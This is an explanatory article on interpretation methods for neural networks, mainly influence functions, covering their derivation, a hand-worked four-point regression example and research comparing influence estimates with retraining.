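# Influence functions, SHAP and the information bottleneck as interpretation tools for neural networks

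## What is there to explain about a neural network's decision?

Influence functions, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and the information bottleneck are three methods for interpreting neural networks. An influence function estimates how much each training example affected a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the parts of the input. The information bottleneck measures how much information about the input the network retains internally, and how much of that information is relevant to the right answer. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) opens with the question "Why did the system make this prediction?" This question can be read in at least three ways, and a good answer to one reading may not help with another.

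### How a network arrives at a prediction

A network is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, and returns a score. Each number in the input is a feature. A simple rule then turns the score into a decision. For example, a bank might approve every application that scores above one half.

Between the input and the score lie layers of simple units. In the form that Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, use, layer k computes

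h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k)

Here h_{k−1} is the list of outputs from the layer before, W_k is a matrix of weights, b_k is a list of constants called biases, and σ is a fixed function, in their case one that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights and biases of all the layers are the network's parameters, written θ. For a given input, the outputs of a layer's units are called activations, and together they form the network's representation of that input at that layer, written T. The parameters are fixed after training, but T still changes with the input.

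Training is the search for parameters θ that make the average loss over a set of training points small. Each training point is a pair z = (x, y) of an input and its correct label. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that grows as the network's score f(x) moves away from the label. A common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)².

The gradient is the list of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. With a large dataset, engineers estimate the gradient from a few training points at a time, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

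Koh and Liang write θ̂ for the parameters that minimize the average loss, and their derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Deep networks rarely meet this assumption, since their loss can have many local minima and training often stops before reaching any of them.

### A model with four training points

A model small enough to work out by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, so there are four possible inputs, all equally likely. The label is 1 for (1,1) and 0 for the other three. The model is

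f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

with three parameters, b, w₁ and w₂. Start all three at zero. The model then scores every input 0, the average squared error is 1/4, and each of the three partial derivatives equals −1/2. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves every parameter up to 0.05 and brings the average loss down to about 0.19. Repeating the step long enough leads to the same place as the textbook method of least squares, which solves for the minimum directly:

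f(x) = −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Label y | Score f(x) | Error f(x) − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 3/4 | −1/4 |

At these values the gradient of the average loss is zero, and the loss is at its minimum of 1/16. The model cannot fit all four labels exactly, because scoring the first three inputs 0 would require b, w₁ and w₂ to be zero, and it would then score (1,1) as 0 too. The fit misses every label by a quarter, but a threshold of one half still gives the correct decision for all four inputs. The scores are not probabilities, since one of them is negative.

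This model is barely a neural network, since it has one layer with one unit and no curve σ. Its formula is also fully visible, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The model is a good test case because anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula. It cannot reproduce the problems that come with depth, such as a loss with many minima. The number to explain with each of the three methods in turn is the score f(1,1) = 3/4.

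### Three questions about one score

One way to explain why the score is 3/4, rather than 1/4 or 1, is to look at the training data. The parameters depend on the four training points, and a different set of points would in general have led to different parameters and a different score. Koh and Liang note that most earlier work on interpretation took the model as fixed and studied how it turned an input into an output. They wanted to trace the model back to its training data, so they asked what the prediction would be if one training point had been left out.

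Statisticians had long asked how individual data points affect models much simpler than neural networks. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measures a point's importance by deleting it, refitting the regression and checking how far the estimate moves. In one example, which uses employment data for 1947 to 1962, deleting 1951 moved the estimate most, although the model fitted 1956 worse. The most influential point is therefore not always the one with the largest error. Retraining a large network once for every deleted point takes far too much computation, so an influence function uses derivatives to estimate the result.

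We can also take the parameters as given and ask how much of the 3/4 score for (1,1) comes from x₁ and how much from x₂. SHAP addresses this question by giving each feature a number for one particular prediction, based on how the model's output changes as features become known. Even in the four-point model, the formula alone does not determine the split. Both features have weight 1/2, but the credit x₁ gets for being 1 depends on what other values it might have had.

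The remaining question is what happens between input and output. The four-point model gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same score, so someone who has only the score cannot tell which of the two inputs produced it. This loss is harmless because both inputs have the label 0. In a deep network, information is lost layer after layer. Tishby and Zaslavsky point out that each layer receives only the output of the one before, so later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost. The information bottleneck measures, in bits, how much information a representation retains about the input and how much about the label. The idea came from cases like speech. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) note in *The information bottleneck method* that a transcript takes up far less room than the recording but loses nothing about the words. Which information is relevant depends on the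 label, since the transcript does lose the speaker's voice, and that would be a serious loss if the task were to identify the speaker.

All three ideas are older than their use in deep learning. Hampel (1974) studied the derivative behind influence functions in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, three years before Cook's deletion measure. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced the value that underlies SHAP as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Tishby and Zaslavsky brought the bottleneck into deep learning in 2015, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) followed it through training in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning in 2017, the year Lundberg and Lee published SHAP.

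Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that much of the difference between the three questions is one of perspective. In their scheme, an attribution method assigns scores to input features, training points or internal components, and the techniques for computing the scores are largely shared: removing an item and observing the change, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation. SHAP and influence functions fit this scheme well, but the information bottleneck fits it badly because it measures a whole layer and does not credit any particular unit with part of the output.

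Although these methods share techniques, their answers are not interchangeable, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that they are. They give the example of a model whose feature scores give no sign that it relies on sensitive attributes, even though some of its neurons encode biased patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, are blunter about what each approach leaves out. Methods such as SHAP identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. Training-data attribution traces the behaviour to the data and ignores the internal computation.

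### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one input, while a global explanation describes the model across all its inputs. The four-point model has a short global explanation: changing either feature from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1/2, whatever the value of the other. In a deep network, the curves σ make a feature's effect depend on the values of the other features, so the same feature can decide one loan application and make no difference to the next.

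SHAP is designed as a local method, which Lundberg and Lee define as one that explains a prediction f(x) "based on a single input x". Influence functions fall between local and global. Removing a training point changes the parameters, and so potentially every prediction the model makes, but the usual calculation gives only the effect on the test point whose prediction is being explained. The information bottleneck in its original form is global, since its quantities are averages over all the inputs that might occur. It gives a figure for a layer of the network but no separate figure for an input such as (1,1), so it has to be extended before it can explain a single decision.

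### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can persuade people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. For methods that explain a decision through the training data, faithfulness also has to cover the training process. In one of their examples, a judge receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

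Testing whether an explanation helps people does not show whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

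They conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This seems right for a deep network, but it is too strong for a model like the four-point one, where people can read the formula and judge the explanation well. However, a method that succeeds on such a model may still fail on a network that nobody can read.

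So researchers test explanations against the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, someone who learns that the two features of the four-point model count equally can correctly predict that (0,1) and (1,0) get the same score. Other tests remove parts of the input. The sufficiency test keeps only the features the explanation singles out and checks that the score stays about the same, while the comprehensiveness test deletes those features and checks that the score falls.

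Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both reasonable tests of an explanation, but they can disagree completely. Suppose a model scores a film review 1 if it contains "superb" or "wonderful", and a review contains both. An explanation that singles out "superb" does perfectly on sufficiency, because that word alone keeps the model's score at 1. It gets zero on comprehensiveness, because the model's score stays at 1 when "superb" is removed and "wonderful" remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that whoever picks a test has to justify those choices for the intended use. This matters in practice in the United States, where a lender that turns down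 an applicant must state the principal reasons.

There is no ground truth for which input features led a network to its decision. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) show that nine popular methods mark noticeably different pixels as the reason a network classified one photograph as a bird. They name the lack of a ground truth as a main obstacle to determining which method is right. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful on some inputs, because explanations simplify. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

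One advantage of influence functions is that researchers can test them directly. They estimate what would happen without a given training point, so a researcher with enough computing power can delete the point, retrain the network and compare the results. The information bottleneck raises a different difficulty, because even an accurate estimate of the information in a layer may not show whether the network's decision depended on it.

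## What does an influence function measure?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect, which is how much a prediction or a loss would change if one training point were deleted and the model retrained. Koh and Liang avoid retraining by calculating how fast the parameters change when the point's weight in the average loss changes very slightly. They then multiply that rate by the full change in weight from deleting the point to estimate the effect of deletion. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to robust statistics, where it was called the "infinitesimal jackknife" as early as 1972.

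### Deriving the formula

Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training points, which θ̂ minimises. Now give one training point z an extra weight ε. The new parameters θ̂(ε) minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original problem. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, so θ̂(−1/n) is the model trained without z.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

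∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Call the move Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂. The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, and over a small move it changes by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, with one row and one column for each parameter. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ̂). Strictly, it also contains the change in z's own gradient over the move, ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ, but this is a small weight times a small move, and the derivation drops it. That leaves

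HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the parameters, −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). With a single parameter, this is minus the slope of z's loss divided by the curvature of the average loss.

The chain rule turns a change in the parameters into a change in the loss at a test point:

influence of z on the test loss = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z is a step of −1/n, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is

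L(z_test, θ̂₋z) − L(z_test, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

To explain a score instead of a loss, replace the test point's loss gradient with the gradient of the score f(x_test).

The sign of an influence score is easy to misread because papers define influence differently. Koh and Liang define it as the effect of adding weight to a training point, so a positive score marks a harmful point, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues define it in *Under the Influence* (2026) as the effect of removing the point, so a positive score marks a helpful one. All the worked numbers below use the removal definition.

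### What the gradient and the Hessian contribute

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) gives more influence to training points that the model fits badly. In logistic regression, a one-layer model that outputs a probability, the size of this gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives the wrong label. A training point that the model fits almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so removing it changes very little, however much it resembles the test point.

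The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training points, and Koh and Liang describe it as measuring their "resistance" to the removal of z. Removing z moves the parameters only a little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other points constrain them there. It can move them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because z was almost alone in determining them.

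Koh and Liang checked that both factors are necessary on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a logistic regression that distinguished 1s from 7s. Without the factor for training loss, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 seemed to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. Many of the harmful training images were actually 7s. They were so unlike the test image, by the model's measure, that training on them lowered the probability the model gave to the test image being a 7. A search for the training images most similar to the test image would have missed these harmful images.

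### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single minimum and that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Without strict convexity, H may have no inverse. The derivation also assumes an infinitesimal change, so deleting a whole training point always violates this assumption to some degree.

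*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) bounds the error of this approximation. If the loss is smooth, its Hessian stays safely invertible, and the reweighting changes the average gradient and the average Hessian by at most some small amount δ, then the error in the estimated parameters is at most a constant times δ². When a fixed number of points is removed from a dataset of n points, the bound shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and as fast as 1/n² if no single point's gradient grows without limit as the dataset grows. The method is therefore reliable when there is plenty of data and the problem has a well-defined solution. Neural networks usually fail the second condition because, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, their loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions.

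Koh and Liang partly address the case where training stops short of a minimum. They consider reweighting a training point z and then taking one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. Part of this step continues the unfinished training and is the same for every z. The rest is approximately the influence of z. Comparisons between training points can therefore remain valid when the parameters are close to a minimum but not at one.

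They also tested the hinge loss of a support vector machine (SVM), which has a kink. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate how close a point is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing training points. They then computed influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, without changing the trained weights, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects of retraining. This is encouraging for deep networks, since many of them contain similar kinks.

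### Removing a point from the four-point model

The four-point model meets every assumption except that the change is small. Using half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)², simplifies the calculation and leaves the minimum in the same place. The gradient for a training point is its error, f(x) − y, times the list (1, x₁, x₂). The Hessian is the matrix of pairwise products of that list's entries, averaged over the four points. Its inverse has the rows (3, −2, −2), (−2, 4, 0) and (−2, 0, 4).

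The training point (1,1) has an error of −1/4 and a gradient of (−1/4, −1/4, −1/4). Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian gives (1/4, −1/2, −1/2). The estimated effect of removing the point is this vector times 1/n = 1/4, which predicts that b will rise by 1/16 and each weight will fall by 1/8. The predicted change in f(1,1) is 1/16 − 1/8 − 1/8 = −3/16.

We can find the true effect of removing each point without calculation. If we remove (1,1), the three remaining labels are all 0, so the model fits them exactly with b = w₁ = w₂ = 0, and the score f(1,1) falls from 3/4 to 0. If we remove any other point instead, the model can again fit the remaining three points exactly because it has three parameters, so f(1,1) rises to its label, 1.

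| Removed point | Change in f(1,1), predicted | Change in f(1,1), actual | Change in loss at (1,1), predicted | Change in loss at (1,1), actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | +1/16 | +1/4 | −1/64 | −1/32 |
| (0,1) | +1/16 | +1/4 | −1/64 | −1/32 |
| (1,0) | +1/16 | +1/4 | −1/64 | −1/32 |
| (1,1) | −3/16 | −3/4 | +3/64 | +15/32 |

The influence function correctly gives the direction and relative size of each training point's effect on the score of 3/4. The point (1,1) raises the score, the other three lower it, and (1,1) has three times as much effect as each of the others. But every change it predicts in the score is only a quarter of the actual change.

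The formula needs the inverse Hessian to get the sign right for (0,0). The model scores that input −1/4 when the label is 0, so the point pulls b upwards, and removing it would lower every score if the weights stayed fixed. Without the Hessian, the formula gives a change of −1/16 for f(1,1). But (0,1) and (1,0) still have to score close to 0, so when b falls, both weights rise to compensate. The score for (1,1) includes both weights, so it rises overall.

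The fourfold error comes from the size of the step. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes removal as a finite step along a path of gradually changing weights. In the four-point model the path has a simple formula. If (1,1) counts with weight w and the other points with weight 1, then

f(1,1) = 3w / (1 + 3w)

At w = 1 the score is 3/4 and its slope is 3/16, which is what the influence function measures. At w = 1/2 the score is still 0.6. Most of the drop happens as w approaches 0, so a straight line drawn from w = 1 misses it. The loss columns of the table add a second straight-line approximation, because the loss is a curved function of the score, and the predicted loss change for (1,1) is ten times too small.

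### Leverage

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in linear regression, the true leave-one-out effect on a score equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the leverage of the removed point. Leverage is the amount by which the score at a point rises when that point's label is raised by 1 and the model is refit. It depends only on the inputs and lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the training points add up to the number of parameters. The four-point model has three parameters and four symmetrically placed points, so each point has leverage 3/4, and the true effect is 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 times the influence estimate.

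The error is small when each point has low leverage. If the dataset held a hundred copies of each of the four points, the fitted model would be the same, but each copy would have a leverage of 0.0075, and the estimated effect of removing one copy would be less than 1 per cent too small.

The ranking in the table is right because all four leverages are equal. Hu and colleagues construct a regression with unequal leverages. The influence function ranks one point first, but removing a different point, which has the highest leverage, changes the prediction more. This is a problem because investigators are often looking for unusual points with high leverage.

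For a group of points, the formula adds up the individual estimates, which can be badly wrong. For removing both (0,0) and (1,1), it gives 1/16 − 3/16 = −1/8, but the two remaining points cannot determine three parameters, so f(1,1) could take any value. The estimates are better in less extreme cases. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training data from five datasets, 1,700 groups in each, and retrained logistic regressions. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small.

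Koh and colleagues also show that a single Newton step, using the Hessian computed on the remaining data, is much more accurate and is exact for a quadratic loss. This step keeps the term that the derivation dropped, which accounts for the whole error in the score in the four-point model. However, it requires a new Hessian for every group.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses a correction that needs less computation. It divides each point's estimate by 1 − h, where h is a version of leverage suited to logistic regression. In tests on images, sounds and emails, with up to 5 per cent of the data removed, the ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled one stayed close to the result of retraining. The gap between the two was largest when the model had about as many parameters as training points, or more. It vanished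 when data were plentiful or large parameters were strongly penalised. So underestimation also occurs outside toy models, even when the loss is convex.

### Changing a training point instead of removing it

The same method answers a finer question: what would the prediction be if a training point had been different? Koh and Liang move a weight ε from z to an altered point z′. The influence of the swap is the influence of z′ minus that of z, and a complete swap moves a weight of 1/n, so

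change in parameters ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

The alteration need not be small, because the weight can shift gradually from one point to the other even if nothing lies between them. The formula therefore also works for words and labels. For a small change δ to a continuous input, the difference in brackets is approximately ∇ₓ∇_θ L(z, θ̂) δ, where the matrix ∇ₓ∇_θ L(z, θ̂) describes how the gradient changes with each input feature. Multiplying the formula by the test point's gradient gives the effect of each feature on the test loss. This can show which parts of a training example mattered for a prediction, as well as which example did.

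In the four-point model, the influence estimate is exact for changing the label of (1,1), but not for removing the point. If the label changes from 1 to 0, the formula predicts that f(1,1) will fall by 3/4. All four labels are then 0, so the score does fall from 3/4 to 0. In linear regression with squared error, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so deleting a point changes it but relabelling one does not.

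### Computing influence without the Hessian

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Building and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for p parameters, which is out of the question. Koh and Liang never build it. They compute the single vector

s_test = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test, θ̂)

once for each test point. The predicted effect of removing any training point is then the product of s_test with that point's gradient, divided by n.

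Finding s_test relies on a method from *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994). The product of the Hessian with a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. A program can compute this rate exactly without storing the Hessian, using about as much computation as one more gradient.

Multiplying a vector by H takes little compute, but s_test requires multiplying by the inverse of H. One option is the conjugate gradient method, which looks for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. The minimum is at t = H⁻¹v, and each step needs only a product of H with a vector. An exact answer takes p steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step runs through the whole training set.

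The other option, which Koh and Liang adapted from *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan, 2016), uses a series. For a number h between 0 and 1,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

and the same holds for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range, which scaling down the loss can ensure. The algorithm starts with r₀ = v and repeats

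rⱼ = v + (I − H̃) rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and H̃ is the Hessian of a single randomly chosen training point. On average H̃ equals H, so the result settles around H⁻¹v, and averaging several runs reduces the noise.

The series converges slowly where the loss is nearly flat. In a direction with curvature 0.001, it needs about 4,600 terms to come within 1 per cent of its limit. Deep networks have many such directions, which is why Zhu and Cangelosi describe the method as computationally demanding even though each step takes little computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a single test point can take several hours. They add that retraining the model repeatedly may even be faster for explaining a great many predictions, because the same retrained models can be used for every test point. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) proposes to avoid the iteration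 by using a network's layered structure to multiply by the inverse Hessian directly.

### Koh and Liang's comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the estimates on a logistic regression that sorted MNIST digits into ten classes, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. The random series was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, even though it didn't use every training image. These conditions were favourable because the loss was convex and there were seven training images for every parameter.

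Koh and Liang's harder test used a convolutional network, a type of network designed for images. They limited it to 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the training set so that they could retrain it repeatedly. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite, meaning that the loss did not curve upwards in every direction. They therefore damped the Hessian by adding 0.01 times the identity matrix. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

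That is a good result for a network that breaks most of the assumptions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Correlation ignores scale, so the predicted and actual changes in score in the four-point model have a correlation of exactly 1 despite the fourfold error. The test covered only images the formula had picked out, so it could not reveal influential images the formula had missed. The retraining also started from the network's existing weights and ran for 30,000 steps, which keeps the new network closer to the old one than training from scratch would. Later work on larger networks found much poorer agreement.

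### Using influence to find faults in the data

Koh and Liang also used influence to compare two models trained to tell dogs from fish, both of which classified the same photograph of a fish correctly. One was an SVM that compared images pixel by pixel. For this model, training images farther from the photograph in pixel space had less influence, and nearby fish mostly helped while nearby dogs mostly hurt. The other was Inception v3, a deep network of which they retrained only the last layer. For this model, pixel distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. The predictions alone would not have shown that the two models relied on their data so differently.

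In another experiment, Koh and Liang planted a fault and tried to find it. They used data on 20,000 diabetic patients and a logistic regression with 127 features that predicted whether each patient would be readmitted to hospital. Only 24 patients were children under ten, and three of them had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmitted children out of four. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger ones than the feature marking a child, but the influence of the training patients did. For a misclassified child picked at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who were readmitted had pushed the prediction the wrong way, and the fourth had pushed it the right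 way. The formula for changes to a training input then showed that the feature marking a child accounted for much of the effect.

It makes sense that the method works well here. Only those four patients had any bearing on the coefficient for children, so the other 20,000 did little to constrain it. The gap was also so wide that it might still have shown even if each estimate had been several times too large or too small.

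In the last experiment, Koh and Liang looked for wrong labels in a collection of emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail. They flipped 10 per cent of the 4,147 training labels at random and simulated a person checking emails one by one and correcting any wrong label. They ranked the emails by self-influence, the predicted rise in an email's own loss if it were not in the training set. Checking in this order repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails with the highest loss, and both methods beat a random order. The four-point model may explain why. In linear regression, self-influence is the squared error multiplied by the leverage. A wrong label with high leverage pulls the model towards itself, which reduces its own error, so a ranking by loss alone would put it too far down the list.

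## Do influence scores predict the effect of retraining a network?

Influence scores predict the effect of retraining well for convex models with plenty of data, but often not for deep networks. Researchers disagree about whether the scores or the comparison with retraining is at fault. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects came from a network with only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether such a result extends to larger networks.

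### The evidence that influence scores are fragile

Basu and colleagues started with networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. They took the test flower with the highest loss and compared the influence estimates with the results of retraining for the most influential sixth of the training points. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also considerably lower for an eight-layer network than for shallow ones. Using the exact Hessian made little difference, so a poor approximation of it cannot be the main cause. The loss curved more sharply in the deeper networks, which probably means a straight-line estimate was accurate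 over a shorter distance.

They then repeated Koh and Liang's experiment with a small convolutional network and a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 most influential training images the estimates again agreed with retraining, although the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. For training images around the 30th percentile of influence, agreement was much worse. Koh and Liang had checked only the top images, which made the method look more reliable than it is.

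On the full MNIST dataset, the correlation for the top 40 training images fell from 0.95 for the small convolutional network to 0.24 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. For LeNet, which has about 44,000 parameters, the correlation was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss but 0.28 for one with a typical loss. Correlations on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, were generally higher but less regular, and weight decay sometimes lowered them. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two randomly chosen test images were both below 0.15.

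The ImageNet result also casts doubt on the test itself. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the full training set, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

### Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

Part of the mismatch comes from changes needed to make the formula work on a network. Damping, which Koh and Liang used on their convolutional network, replaces H with H + λI, where λ is a small positive number. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so a flat direction gets a curvature of λ instead of zero.

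Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix

G = average over training points of Jᵀ H_y J

where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has another term, which comes from the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the parameters. Dropping that term guarantees that G never curves downwards, provided that the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error is. Adding any damping then makes the matrix invertible. In the four-point model the score is linear in the parameters, so G and H are identical.

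### Five sources of mismatch

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) responded to the claim that influence functions are fragile by working out why influence scores differ from the effects of retraining. They changed ordinary retraining one step at a time until it became the influence function calculation. Each step accounts for one source of the difference.

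The warm-start gap comes from where retraining begins. Leave-one-out retraining normally starts from the original initial weights, whereas an influence function describes a small move away from the trained weights. With a strictly convex loss, both starting points lead to the same minimum, but when the loss has many minima, they may lead to different ones. In the four-point model, for example, removing both (0,0) and (1,1) leaves f(1,1) undetermined. Gradient descent starting with all parameters at zero stays there and gives f(1,1) = 0. Starting from the trained weights, it stops at the nearest perfect fit, where f(1,1) = 5/12.

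Damping produces the proximity gap. Adding λI to the Hessian is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, where θˢ are the trained parameters. The penalty keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, which ordinary retraining does not do.

The non-convergence gap comes from unfinished training. If someone deletes a data point and continues training, the network changes partly because of the deletion and partly because of the extra training. Bae and colleagues reasonably regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance, since it would have happened without the deletion.

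The remaining two sources are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line, which caused the fourfold error in the four-point model. Solver error comes from multiplying by the inverse Hessian only approximately. For instance, stopping the random series early has the same effect as adding more damping.

Bae and colleagues measured all five sources of the difference between influence scores and retraining, on tasks that included regression, image classification and language modelling. The three gaps accounted for most of the difference, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. In a small transformer trained on newspaper text, unfinished training contributed the most. Weight decay reduced all five, which agrees with Basu and colleagues, but depth had no strong effect, which contradicts their findings.

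### The proximal Bregman response function

If the three gaps account for most of the mismatch, an influence function may be a good estimate of something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of a training point z, it is the list of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θˢ(xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

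The sum penalises any change in the network's predictions on the training points. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new prediction lies above the tangent line drawn at the old one:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − L′(yˢ)(y − yˢ)

For half the squared error, this is ½(y − yˢ)², so the network's own earlier predictions replace the labels. This removes the effect of unfinished training, because without the middle term the trained parameters θˢ would already be the minimum.

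The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, which partly undoes the network's fit to that point. The last term is the damping penalty.

The four-point model shows how much λ matters. Suppose we remove (1,1) and set λ = 1/4, which is far more damping than the 0.001 in these experiments. The PBRF leaves b at −1/4 and lowers each weight from 1/2 to 3/8, so f(1,1) falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The influence function with the same damping predicts 5/8, and retraining gives 0. Without damping, the PBRF also gives 0, because this model has converged and has a single minimum.

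To compare the methods on MNIST, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training images one at a time. These are the Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, between the influence estimates and each way of computing the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
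| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, the correlations with retraining are very noisy. The multilayer perceptron's correlation was −0.55, but its rank correlation for the same comparison was 0.01, so the −0.55 does not show that influence scores rank the deletions in reverse order. The PBRF column is much more consistent, although LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

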